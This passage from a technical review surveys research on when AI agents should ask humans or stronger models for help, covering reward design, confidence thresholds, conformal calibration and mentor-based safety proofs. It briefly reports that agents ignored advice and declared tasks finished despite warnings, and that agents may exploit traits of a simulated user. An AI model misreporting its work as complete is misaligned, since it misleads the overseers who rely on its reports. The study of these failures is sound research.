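Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to ask questions. The agent received a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found, but no reward for solving the task.

In a task with four gaps, a question that finds one earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, and a question that misses loses 0.1. A question is therefore worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a gap. This threshold is low, but the reward still discourages asking too many questions. An agent that found four of five gaps with fifty questions would get 1.2 − 4.6 + 0.8 = −2.6, compared with 0 for asking no questions.

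The researchers trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 programming tasks, then tested each on 30 new tasks per domain. *HiL Bench* gives these results:

| Test domain | Ask-F1 before | Trained on the other domain | Trained on the same domain | Tasks solved, before and after same-domain training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 18% | 30% | 46% | 11% → 24% |
| Programming | 4% | 12% | 21% | 1% → 7% |

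Training in one domain improved Ask-F1 in the other a little under half as much as training directly in that other domain did. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it can't resolve alone. But both domains use the same helper program and the same rules for what counts as a gap, so the model may partly have learned how to phrase questions for that program. The gains in solved tasks are also small in absolute terms, at about four extra database tasks and two extra programming tasks.

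Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model, by rewarding questions for being both relevant and answerable. The model asks all its questions before a separate programming agent starts work. They decided against using the agent's success as the reward because running the whole agent for every set of questions would have taken too much computation and wouldn't have shown which question had helped.

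CLARITI was trained with a reward based on an analysis of which missing facts were most closely linked to failure, in which error messages ranked first. The reward favoured questions about such facts and questions the user could answer from the original description. It discouraged generic questions and questions whose answers the agent already had. About 26% of CLARITI's questions concerned error information, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

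The programming agent solved 22.4% of 250 tasks with no questions and 41.6% with the full description. With simulated users, it solved 36.8% after CLARITI's questions and 35.6% after GPT-5's, a difference of only three tasks, but CLARITI asked 3.0 questions on average and GPT-5 asked 5.1. When the researchers dropped the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%, only slightly better than with no questions. They attribute this to useless exchanges cluttering the text the agent worked from. Asking everything in advance avoids repeated interruptions for the user, but it would miss many of the gaps in HiL-Bench.

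A newer method measures how much each reply helps. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained models to answer questions about tables and texts, some of them ambiguous. For each clarifying question, they compute

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it).

The probabilities come from a frozen copy of the model, so the measure doesn't change during training. If a reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1, and the reward is 0.3 times that. The gain is similar to the value of information, but it is based on the probability of the correct answer instead of the return. Computing it requires the correct answer, which is known during training but not when the agent is in use.

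This reward can't teach a model to ask if the model never asks, and Li and colleagues' model never asked anything after they fitted it to examples of good conversations. They therefore added 0.3 to the reward for asking about an ambiguous question and subtracted 0.3 for failing to, or for asking about a clear one. After training with these changes, a 7-billion-parameter version asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous questions and 26% of clear ones, with GPT-4o as the simulated user.

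### Do agents learn the simulator's habits?

A simulated user replies at once, never gets bored and usually has the full task description in view. An agent trained with one may learn to exploit these traits and do worse with people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real users with 31 language-model simulators on customer-service tasks. The simulators made the tasks easier, inflated agents' success rates and gave uniformly positive feedback even where people expressed dissatisfaction.

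Sun and colleagues tested their trained agent with four simulators that were not used in training. Its task score stayed between 54.7 and 58.1, compared with 56.3 for the original simulator. The interaction score varied more, from 74.9 to 89.5, but each simulator also rated how much effort the questions took to answer, so some of that variation may come from more lenient judging. The agent clearly works with more than one model, but all five simulators were OpenAI models with the same instructions and probably behave alike in many ways.

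In a better test, with real users, 33 people with programming experience worked through 300 sessions with three agents whose names they couldn't see. They gave the PPP agent an average overall score of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the same model before training and 3.79 for GPT-5. The PPP agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, and participants judged the number of questions about right in 79% of cases. It solved 71% of the problems, about the same as before training (70%) and fewer than GPT-5 (85%). Its higher rating after training therefore probably reflects how it dealt with people more than the quality of its code.

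Some effects of training with a simulated user showed up with real users. The PPP agent had asked a negligible number of high-effort questions in simulation, but it asked real users more of them than either of the other agents did. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to a mismatch between simulated and real effort. Participants also complained that the agent asked too many questions or generic ones, and that it repeated itself when they couldn't supply a detail. They had seen the full problem description and the correct fix, so they knew at least as much as the simulated user, and often much more than people who report a bug in their own software.

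ReHAC offers some earlier evidence that a policy trained with a simulated helper can transfer to people. Feng and colleagues trained one policy on records with GPT-4 as the helper and another on records with human helpers, then tested both with people. The policy trained with GPT-4 earned the higher reward at two of the three penalties for asking. Feng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's behaviour was more consistent and so easier to learn from. The people who produced the training records could consult GPT-4's answers, which may have made the two kinds of helper unusually similar.

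Together, these studies suggest that an agent can learn from a simulated user to ask when a request is vague, and that it still does so with real people. They give much less evidence that the agent can predict which questions people will find easy to answer, because it learned this from a simulated user that already had the answers.

Training with a less ideal simulated user doesn't necessarily prepare an agent for incomplete replies. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly removed up to 40% of the sentences in a simulated user's replies. An agent trained with complete replies succeeded in 85.5% of booking tasks when replies stayed complete, but in 74.6% when 40% of sentences were removed. Training with equally incomplete replies raised the lower rate to only 74.8%. Instructing agents to ask more made them ask five times as often after an incomplete reply,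 but changed their success rate by less than 2 percentage points.

Part of the difficulty is that GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same credit, so a useful question in a failed attempt becomes less likely, along with the mistake that caused the failure. Bao and colleagues had the agent write down at each step what it needed, what was missing and how it was filling the gap. Their method then compares steps from different attempts that reached the same situation. With this step-level credit, training on incomplete replies raised success to 81.5%. The agent had started with supervised training on 33 conversations, but another method with the same start reached only 59.1%, so the gain can't be due to the conversations alone.

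Other researchers are trying to make simulated users behave more like people. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), assistants trained with a specially trained simulator met more of the evaluation's criteria than those trained with an ordinary model prompted to act as a user. *MIMESIS* (2026) fits its simulator to real conversations between people and assistants and, for some conversations, to people's own accounts of why they wrote each message. A simulator could learn from such records, but not from a complete task description, which questions people ignore or can't answer.

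## Do learned policies beat fixed confidence thresholds and schedules?

The evidence so far is mixed. In *Just Ask*, a learned policy and a confidence threshold performed about equally well, while the Spot robot explored more ground with a learned policy than with a hand-written trigger. A threshold has only one number to set, and an engineer can easily see why it triggered a request. A learned policy therefore has to perform noticeably better to be worth the extra work.

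### The rules to beat

A network that chooses among actions first gives each action a raw score zᵢ, called a logit. It then converts the logits into probabilities, pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ). Designers commonly measure confidence in three ways:

- The top probability is the probability of the likeliest action.
- The margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities.
- The entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, rises as the probabilities spread out, so the agent asks when it is high.

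These measures can rank the same decisions differently. Suppose a robot has four possible moves. At one junction it gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and at another 0.5, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.16. The top probability is the same at both. The margin is 0 at the first junction and 0.33 at the second, so a robot using a margin rule is more likely to ask for help at the first. The entropy is 1 bit at the first and 1.79 bits at the second, so a robot using an entropy rule is more likely to ask at the second.

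Some rules use the logits directly, for example the largest logit or log Σ e^(zⱼ). Adding the same constant to every logit changes both values but not the probabilities.

A novelty detector measures how unfamiliar an input is, rather than how confident the agent is in its choice. One such method, Deep SVDD, trains a network to map familiar inputs to points near a chosen centre. The agent asks for help when a new input lands too far from that centre. This could catch cases where the agent is confident about something it has never seen. It could also trigger needless requests, since a robot may cope well with a corridor of an unfamiliar colour.

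Under a fixed schedule, the agent asks for help regardless of its confidence, for example every five steps, at the start and end of a task, or with a fixed probability at each step. Random requests are a useful control. If a learned policy does no better than the same number of requests made at random, it may have learned how often to ask but not when.

### A threshold with a guarantee

A designer who sets a threshold by hand doesn't know what failure rate it will produce. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) solved this problem with conformal prediction in *Robots That Ask For Help*. In their system, KnowNo, a language model plans a robot's next step. If the instruction is "place the bowl in the microwave" and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, the model writes four candidate steps. The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and records the probability the model gives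 to each.

To calibrate the threshold, the researchers collected 400 scenarios and labelled the correct option in each. A scenario's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option. For a success rate of 85%, the basic method takes the 341st-lowest score, because 401 × 0.85 is 340.85, which rounds up to 341. If that score is 0.7, then in a new scenario the robot keeps every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.3. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

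The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the other 400, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is among the lowest 341 is 341/401, or just over 85%. In that case, the correct option is among those the robot keeps, and either the robot carries it out or the person picks it.

This guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the researchers might have collected, but a robot has only one, which may be unusually easy. Ren and colleagues therefore tightened the threshold until the guarantee held for 99% of possible calibration sets. With 400 scenarios, this means calibrating for about 89% success to be reasonably sure of 85%.

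The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate for the guarantee to hold. When they are poor, calibration sets a lower threshold for keeping an option, so the robot keeps more options and asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues saw this when they replaced Google's PaLM 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E. Planning success stayed at 87%, but the share of scenarios in which the robot asked for help rose from 67% to 86%. Yuan and colleagues also warn that badly shaped probabilities make a robot ask too much. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the planner to account for calibration. On missions unlike those used for calibration, its help rate was 49% lower than that of another trained planner.

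Longer tasks need a different calibration because each step depends on the ones before it. KnowNo calibrates on whole tasks, scoring each by the lowest probability that the correct option received at any step. In one test, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes. The target success rate was 75%, and the robot achieved 74% over 50 trials, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. With a simpler rule, which kept adding options until their combined probability reached a preset level, the robot needed help at 72% of steps for the same planning success.

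The guarantee assumes that new tasks resemble the calibration tasks, that the person always answers correctly, and that the robot recognises the objects and can carry out the plan. It also counts every failure equally, so a KnowNo robot could still ask at the wrong fork of the two. The method limits help only indirectly, by keeping the average number of options small rather than minimising the number of requests.

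### Unfamiliar tasks and an unfamiliar helper

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) presents YRC-Bench, which tests agents that have mastered one set of tasks on different ones, such as larger mazes, harder video-game levels or blocks in new colours. At each step, the agent can hand control to an expert or take it back. It has no access to the expert or the new tasks while it learns when to ask. The experts were programs. Most had trained on the new tasks, but those for the robot arm followed hand-written rules.

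Each step the expert takes reduces the reward by αR̄, where R̄ is the expert's average return divided by the average number of steps it needs. If the expert averages a return of 10 over 50 steps, R̄ is 0.2. When α is 0.5, each expert step reduces the reward by 0.1, so an agent that hands over the whole task gets a return of 10 − 5 = 5. When α is 1, it gets a return of 0.

People differ in how they value an expert's time, so the benchmark uses six values of α between 1/6 and 1 and measures the area under the curve of average return against α. In the example, an agent that always hands over to the expert averages about 4.2 across the six values, while an agent that never asks and earns 6 on its own averages 6. The measure therefore favours agents that use the expert sparingly.

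A designer who can't consult the expert still has to choose a threshold. Danesh and colleagues chose theirs by simulation. The agent stood in for the expert, because it had mastered the training tasks, and a weakened copy, usually with half as much training, stood in for the agent. They recorded the copy's confidence, tried 11 thresholds spread across the range of values, and kept the one that worked best. This method requires some idea of how badly the agent will do on the new tasks. The researchers left out environments for which they couldn't produce a suitably weak copy.

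In a comparison of 23 methods in 19 environments, no method was best in more than three. The 23 methods include five confidence measures and several versions of Deep SVDD with different inputs, so similar methods split some of the wins. Even so, asking at random with a tuned probability was one of the stronger methods. In five environments, the best method was a rule that needed no tuning, such as always asking, never asking or tossing a coin. Confidence was therefore a poor guide to when the agent should hand over control in many of these environments.

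Confidence thresholds significantly outperformed Deep SVDD, a novelty detector, in 10 environments. However, an appendix describes the agent as handing over control when its novelty score is low, the opposite of the rule in the main text. If the code also does this, the comparison is weak evidence about novelty detection.

To see how much better an asking policy could be, Danesh and colleagues trained neural networks by reinforcement learning on the new kinds of task, with the real expert. In 10 of the 19 environments, the best of these networks did substantially better than the simpler method that had done best in that environment.

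These networks had information that the other methods lacked, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Choosing thresholds using the real expert and the new tasks barely improved performance in most environments. A single threshold seems too simple for many of these tasks. The networks also did better in 15 environments when they could observe the environment directly instead of relying only on the agent's internal signals. An agent trained to work alone may not develop an easily readable signal of when it needs help.

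The experiment shows that better asking policies exist, but YRC-Bench does not solve the problem of learning them without the expert. The problem would be harder with real helpers, because the experts in YRC-Bench were always available and asking them carried a fixed penalty.

A threshold can also detect that an agent is uncertain without measuring whether the helper's advice is good. Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When to ASK* with an agent that has to cross a frozen lake, laid out as a grid, without falling into holes.

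The helper, a Qwen2.5 language model, suggested the next move. To measure uncertainty, the researchers ran the agent's network 100 times, each with about a fifth of its units switched off at random. They added the disagreement between runs to the average entropy within runs. This sum equals the entropy of the averaged probabilities, so the method is an entropy threshold with a steadier estimate of entropy.

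On new 8×8 maps, the size it had trained on, the agent gained almost nothing from help. It reached the goal 79% of the time with or without the best helpers, and 71% with a 3-billion-parameter helper. On smaller maps, it almost never succeeded alone. With a 32-billion-parameter helper, it succeeded on 95% of 4×4 maps and 58% of 7×7 maps, but with helpers of 3 to 14 billion parameters, it succeeded at most 7% of the time.

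On the smaller maps, the agent's uncertainty exceeded the threshold at every step. The rule correctly detected that the agent was struggling, but it didn't select the best moments for help. The agent also consulted weak helpers as often as strong ones. Monteiro and colleagues had to tune the threshold separately for different helpers, and mid-sized models needed thresholds above 0.9 to suppress their bad advice.

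### Learning when to consult a stronger model

Learning is easier when the agent can practise with its real helper on similar tasks. Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) did this in *Ask Your Advisor* with ARIA, a small controller that decides when a cheaper language model (Google's Gemini 3 Flash) should consult a stronger one (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The stronger model gives written advice, and the cheaper one continues the work.

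ARIA can ask before each new instruction, when progress stalls, and just before the agent delivers its answer. It describes the situation with three facts:

- the stage of the task (the first opportunity to ask, the next two, any later one, or just before delivery)
- the latest output (none, clean, or containing an error)
- whether the agent has already received advice

These give 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 states. For each one, ARIA stores an action value for asking and another for staying silent. The return for a task is

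G = Y − κN, with κ = λc̄/Δ,

where Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and N is the number of requests. The average cost of a request is c̄, and Δ is the average amount spent per task when the agent asks at every opportunity. The main experiments set λ to 0.10, which makes asking at every opportunity about as costly as losing a tenth of a solved task. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from real software projects, c̄ was $0.049 and Δ was $0.166, so each request subtracted about 0.03.

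In Monte Carlo learning, the agent waits until the task ends and then credits each decision with the result, minus the penalties from that point on. If the agent asks twice and succeeds, the first request gets a credit of 0.94 and the second 0.97. If it fails, they get −0.06 and −0.03. The action value of asking in a state is the average of these credits, and ARIA asks when this is higher than the average for staying silent. It acted at random 40% of the time early in training and 10% later to gather evidence on both choices. The table is small enough that about 150 attempts at roughly 50 programming tasks filled most of it.

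The table shows the percentage of new tasks solved, averaged over three runs. Terminal-Bench contains varied command-line tasks, and τ²-bench simulates customer service. The agent could ask for help at most four times per task, except in the first and last rows.

| When the cheaper model gets advice | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 18.0 | 21.3 | 72.5 |
| At random moments | 28.0 | 30.7 | 85.8 |
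| When the system's orchestrator decides | 29.3 | 30.0 | 87.5 |
| At every opportunity | 34.0 | 35.3 | 87.5 |
| At fixed triggers | 41.3 | 34.7 | 83.3 |
| When ARIA decides | 48.0 | 34.7 | 93.3 |
| Stronger model does all the work | 62.0 | 51.3 | 98.3 |

On SWE-bench, ARIA made 2.78 requests per task and the random rule made 2.53, so the 20-point difference between them comes mostly from timing. The fixed triggers, which were set off at the beginning and end of a task and when progress stalled, led to 2.75 requests per task. ARIA beat them by 6.7 points, or about three of the 50 test tasks. Results varied by 3 to 4 points between runs, so this is much weaker evidence than the comparison with the random rule.

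On Terminal-Bench, ARIA only tied with the fixed triggers, although it cost 9% less. Each method solved 12 attempts that the other failed. Sowietzki and colleagues suggest that learned timing works best when similar decisions recur across tasks, which happens less often in a benchmark as varied as Terminal-Bench.

The orchestrator, the language model that coordinates the work, asked for advice only 0.41 times per SWE-bench task, yet it solved slightly more tasks than the random rule, which asked six times as often. The orchestrator may have chosen good moments to ask but asked too rarely.

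The limit of four requests also affects the comparison. When Sowietzki and colleagues let the agent ask at every opportunity, up to ten times, it solved 54.7% of SWE-bench tasks for about $28 per run, compared with 48.0% and $22 for ARIA. With only four requests, an agent following the same rule probably ran out before the end of many tasks. ARIA made more than half of its SWE-bench requests just before delivery, so part of its advantage may come from having requests left at that point.

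ARIA's random choices during training also make it possible to estimate how much advice helped in a given state. On SWE-bench, when the latest output was clean and the agent had received no earlier advice, asking just before delivery raised the chance of success by an estimated 54 percentage points, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 15 to 85 points. A trigger that fires only on error messages would miss these cases.

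Across three training runs on each of three benchmarks, eight of the nine tables favoured asking just before delivery when the output was clean and the agent had already received advice. This was the strongest agreement between the runs, which often disagreed about other states. A designer could easily write the rule about asking before delivery by hand, but on τ²-bench 82% of requests came in the middle of the task, which would have been harder to guess.

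These experiments show that learned timing can beat random requests and sometimes a sensible schedule. They don't compare ARIA with a confidence threshold, because Sowietzki and colleagues considered only methods that need no access to the models' internal probabilities.

### Advice that the agent ignores

Asking for help at the right time doesn't help if the agent ignores the answer. A language model that classified the main cause of each failure attributed 58% of ARIA's remaining failures on SWE-bench to ignored advice. A human reviewer checked 40 failures across several methods and agreed with the classifier on 35, but on only seven of the ten from ARIA. The reviewer also found cases where the stronger model had warned that the work was off track and the agent declared the task finished anyway.

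With random timing, ignored advice accounted for 16% of failures. The share was higher with ARIA, partly because ARIA prevented many failures of other kinds. Failures caused mainly by poor checking fell from 70 to 26. But the number of failures from ignored advice also rose, from roughly 16 to 44 out of 150 attempts. ARIA often asks just before delivery, when the agent ignored advice 36% to 40% of the time.

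The learned action values reflect this habit because they come from the same agent's attempts. If a future version of the agent followed advice more reliably, asking would become more valuable and the controller would need retraining. The navigation robots had a similar problem with following directions, and in both cases a better asking policy could solve only part of the problem.

### A threshold on a learned estimate

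A threshold can also be applied to a learned estimate of failure instead of the agent's own confidence. *R2V Agent* (Hemadri, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network, the router, to estimate the probability that a small language model will fail its task if it carries on. When that probability is high enough, a stronger model takes over for that step. The router's 15 inputs include the small model's entropy, the disagreement between its candidate actions, its progress through the task, and scores from a program that checks the candidates for signs of trouble.

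The threshold follows from the costs. Suppose a step costs c_S with the small model and c_L with the stronger one, and κ is the penalty for leaving the small model in charge when it goes on to fail. Carrying on costs c_S + κp on average, while handing over costs c_L. Handing over is therefore cheaper when

p > (c_L − c_S) / κ.

With costs of 1 and 50 and a penalty of 200, the router should hand over when p exceeds 49/200, or about 0.25. If the penalty is below 49, it should never hand over.

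This calculation needs p to be an accurate probability, so training penalises the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 if the small model failed and 0 if it succeeded. If the model fails in 30% of similar situations, the router minimises this score by estimating 0.3. Training also discourages routers that do well on average but badly under the worst disruptions, such as unreliable tools.

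The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with the share of steps taken by the stronger model in brackets. The results are averages over four small models.

| Rule | HumanEval+ (programming) | TextWorld (household tasks in text) | TerminalBench (command line) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 91.9 (0%) | 64.6 (0%) | 81.1 (0%) |
| Entropy threshold | 92.9 (0.8%) | 64.6 (0.0%) | 87.4 (4.1%) |
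| Hand-written rules | 97.4 (26.6%) | 98.4 (99.9%) | 95.0 (66.0%) |
| R2V | 94.3 (0.6%) | 98.2 (41.7%) | 93.3 (33.9%) |
| Stronger model only | 98.8 (100%) | 98.7 (100%) | 98.1 (100%) |

R2V nearly matched the hand-written rules on TextWorld and TerminalBench with about half as much help or less. The comparison with the entropy threshold is less informative because the threshold and R2V used similar amounts of help only on HumanEval+, where R2V was ahead by 1.4 points. On TextWorld, the threshold never triggered a handover, so the result doesn't show how well it would have done with 40% of steps handed over. A comparison with a rule that made the same number of handovers at random would have shown more clearly how much R2V's timing helped.

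A more basic weakness is that the training labels mark every step of the small model's failed attempts as a failure, including steps before it made any mistake and steps after the task could no longer be saved. The labels come only from attempts without help, so they can't show whether the stronger model would have succeeded.

Let p_H be the probability of failure after a handover. The rule should then be to hand over when

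p − p_H > (c_L − c_S) / κ.

Suppose the small model would fail one task 90% of the time alone and 85% of the time with help, and a second task 40% of the time alone and 5% with help. With a threshold of 0.25, R2V hands both tasks to the stronger model. Only the second handover is worthwhile, because it reduces the chance of failure by 35 percentage points instead of 5. Ignoring how much the help would improve the outcome probably does limited harm in these benchmarks, where the stronger model solved at least 98% of tasks by itself, but it would do more harm if the helper were a novice robot operator.

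In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that should ask for help as rarely as possible while missing no more than a chosen share of the cases in which help would have improved its output. They prove that the best rule is to ask when the probability that help will improve the output exceeds a threshold. A threshold can therefore work well if the agent applies it to this probability rather than to its confidence.

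An agent can find out whether help would have improved its output only by asking for it. Kiyani and colleagues' method therefore makes some requests at random, even when the estimated value of help is low. If it does this 5% of the time, each useful answer it finds represents about 20 similar cases, so the method gives that answer 20 times the usual weight when it adjusts the threshold.

One study compared rules for asking for help in medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household planning and mathematics, using three language models as agents. The help came from stored information, database tools and a stronger model. All the rules were compared at the same rate of missed help. A threshold on the model's own confidence sometimes led to fewer requests than letting the model decide, and sometimes to many more. A score learned from the text of the task led to fewer requests in all 12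 combinations of task and model. The comparison is cleaner than most because the thresholds for confidence and for the learned score were set by the same method. But each problem involved only one decision about asking, so the tests don't measure planning over a long task.

In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) combine a learned score with a guarantee similar to KnowNo's. The score predicts how far a simulated robot arm's next movement will differ from an expert's. Since a large difference doesn't always make the task fail, they calibrate the threshold by running whole tasks and counting failures.

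Suppose the highest acceptable failure rate is 10%, and one threshold leads to 3 failures in 100 calibration tasks. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of 3 or fewer failures would be 0.8%. With ten candidate thresholds and an overall error probability of 10%, a threshold passes if this chance is at most 1%, so this one passes. A threshold with 4 failures would not pass, because the chance of 4 or fewer is 2.4%. Of the thresholds that pass, the method picks the one with the fewest requests for help.

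Liu and colleagues report average success rates 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points higher than those of a similar robot that could not ask. This comparison shows the benefit of getting help more than of timing it well. The guarantee shares the main limitation of KnowNo's, which is that the calibration tasks must come from the same source as the tasks the robot meets in use.

### When a threshold is enough

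A confidence threshold is sensible when mistakes are about equally serious, the helper is usually right, and the agent's confidence falls before it makes an error. A few hundred labelled cases are enough to test the last condition, and conformal calibration can then control the failure rate. A threshold is also reasonable when the agent can't practise with its helper. None of the learned alternatives in YRC-Bench works reliably in that setting, and a designer should check that the threshold beats asking for help at random.

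Learning when to ask for help is more promising when the agent can practise with the real helper, or a realistic substitute, on tasks like those it will meet. It can help most when the agent needs help but its confidence isn't low. This was true of the SWE-bench tasks where advice helped most even though the latest output looked clean, and of the Spot robot, whose policy also estimated how much an operator would help. If tasks vary too much for such patterns to recur, a few well-chosen triggers may work just as well.

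## What can be guaranteed when a mistake cannot be undone?

ARIA learned by trial and error when to consult a stronger model, and its failed attempts did no lasting harm. A surgical robot can't practise on patients in the same way. Theorists have therefore looked for asking policies that are provably safe while the agent is still learning, though the helpers in their results are purely theoretical.

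### Why the usual guarantees fail

Theorists usually judge a learning agent by its regret, which is how much less reward it earns than a reference policy over T steps. Standard algorithms keep average regret low in the long run by trying every action often enough to learn its effects. This works only if the agent can recover from its mistakes, so the proofs assume that someone periodically resets the agent or that it can reach any state from any other. These assumptions often fail outside the laboratory. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) gives the example of descending a slope too steep to climb back up.

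The "Heaven or Hell" problem shows what happens without the assumption. An agent has two actions. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other leads to a reward of 0 forever. The agent can't know which is which, so it has to guess, and its expected regret is about T/2 whatever algorithm it uses.

Some theorists avoid the problem by judging an agent only from the situation it is already in. By that standard, an agent in Hell is behaving optimally, because no action there would earn more. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that this kind of optimality can be dangerous. The paper considers agents that are guaranteed to approach this optimality in every environment a computer could simulate. Unless the true environment offers near-maximal reward forever, such an agent explores so much that any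 given event, including its own destruction, eventually either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to cause.

Xie and colleagues' robots learned to recognise irreversible states from labelled examples, but they had to get stuck to produce those examples, so this approach doesn't solve the problem either.

### Judging the agent against a mentor

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the agent can ask a mentor at any step what the mentor would do. The agent is never reset. It also never observes its rewards, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

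The paper considers only safety. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of getting through the whole run. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's. An agent with a 1 in 1,000 risk at every step gets through 1,000 steps only 37% of the time, so a low average risk isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to approach zero as the run length T grows.

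*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, a later paper by largely the same researchers, adds the goal of earning reward. Its definition is

regret = E[mentor's total reward] − E[agent's total reward],

where the mentor and the agent each run separately for T steps from the same starting state. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the regret is T − 1. Both papers also count requests, because an agent that always asked would have no regret and would never become self-sufficient.

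### When a few requests are not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that access to a mentor who would never cause a catastrophe is not enough to guarantee that an agent avoids one. If the share of steps on which the agent asks for help tends to zero, then in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

In the proof, a state is a number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is perfectly safe. The other action carries a small risk, which is highest in the middle of the section. The mentor knows the safe action everywhere, but the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer about one.

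Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent asks for help 1,000 times in a million steps. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. If a wrong action carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

The mentor in this example follows no simple pattern, but a simple pattern doesn't guarantee safety either. Suppose the mentor takes action 1 in one of the 10,000 sections and action 0 everywhere else, and any departure from the mentor's choice is fatal. With 1,000 requests, the agent has at most about a 10% chance of finding the section that requires action 1. Over a million steps, it will enter that section about 100 times.

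### What the agent has to assume

The positive result rules out both examples. It limits how complicated the mentor's policy can be, and it assumes that what the mentor does in one state is informative about similar states. The papers name this second assumption local generalization. If μ(s, a) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe after action a in state s, and m(s) is the mentor's action there, then

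|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

for some constant L. If L is 0.5 and two states are 0.02 apart, using the mentor's action from one state in the other changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.01. When the agent also has to earn reward, the same kind of limit applies to the probabilities of reaching each next state.

The other main assumptions are:

- The agent can measure how far its current state is from the states in which it has already asked.
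- It knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that class would be learnable if mistakes were harmless.
- The mentor always answers and follows a fixed policy.
- The agent can observe the whole state.

One measure of whether a class is learnable is its VC dimension, the largest number of states on which its policies can produce every combination of two actions. The class of rules "brake when the obstacle is closer than some cutoff" has a VC dimension of 1, because a cutoff can make a car brake or not brake at any one distance, but it can't make the car brake for the farther of two obstacles and not for the nearer. For classes with finite VC dimension, the proof also requires that states don't concentrate too heavily in a small region. Classes that pass a stricter test don't need this requirement, but the braking rules fail that test.

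### When the agent asks

The algorithm in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* keeps a list of candidate policies, each with a weight. At every step it does the following:

1. It proposes an action by a weighted random vote among the candidates.
2. It looks through its records of unfamiliar states for the nearest one in which the mentor took the proposed action.
3. If that state is farther away than a threshold ε, or there is no such state, the agent asks, copies the mentor's action and records the answer.
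4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random with a small probability and reduces the weight of every candidate that disagreed with the mentor. This answer affects later votes but not the current action.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the agent is at position 0.50. The mentor has gone left at 0.48 and right at 0.70. If the vote favours left, the agent goes left without asking. If it favours right, the agent asks, because the nearest state in which the mentor went right is 0.20 away. The agent can therefore ask in a familiar place if the proposed action would be new there.

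The random checks limit how many mistakes the agent makes, while the distance rule limits the harm from each one. When the agent acts on its own, the mentor has taken the same action in a state within ε of the current one, so a mistake adds at most Lε to the risk of catastrophe. The total added risk is therefore at most Lε times the expected number of mistakes.

The agent chooses its settings according to the planned length of the run. Suppose a single number describes the state, L is 1, and we ignore constants and logarithms. For 10,000 steps, the agent makes about 1,000 random checks and sets ε to 0.01. It makes about 10 mistakes, for a total added risk of about 0.1. For 100 million steps, it makes a million checks and sets ε to 0.0001. It makes about 100 mistakes, but the total added risk is only about 0.01 because the agent is more cautious from the start.

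### How fast the requests become rarer

A quantity is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, so that its average per step tends to zero. For example, if an agent made T^(2/3) requests for help, it would make 100 in 1,000 steps and 10,000 in a million. The share of steps with a request would fall from 10% to 1%.

The papers' own rates are slower and depend on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Plaut and colleagues bound the added risk of catastrophe by roughly T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of requests by roughly T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The later algorithm needs fewer requests, at most about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), but its bound on the added risk is slightly weaker, at roughly T^(−1/(2n+2)).

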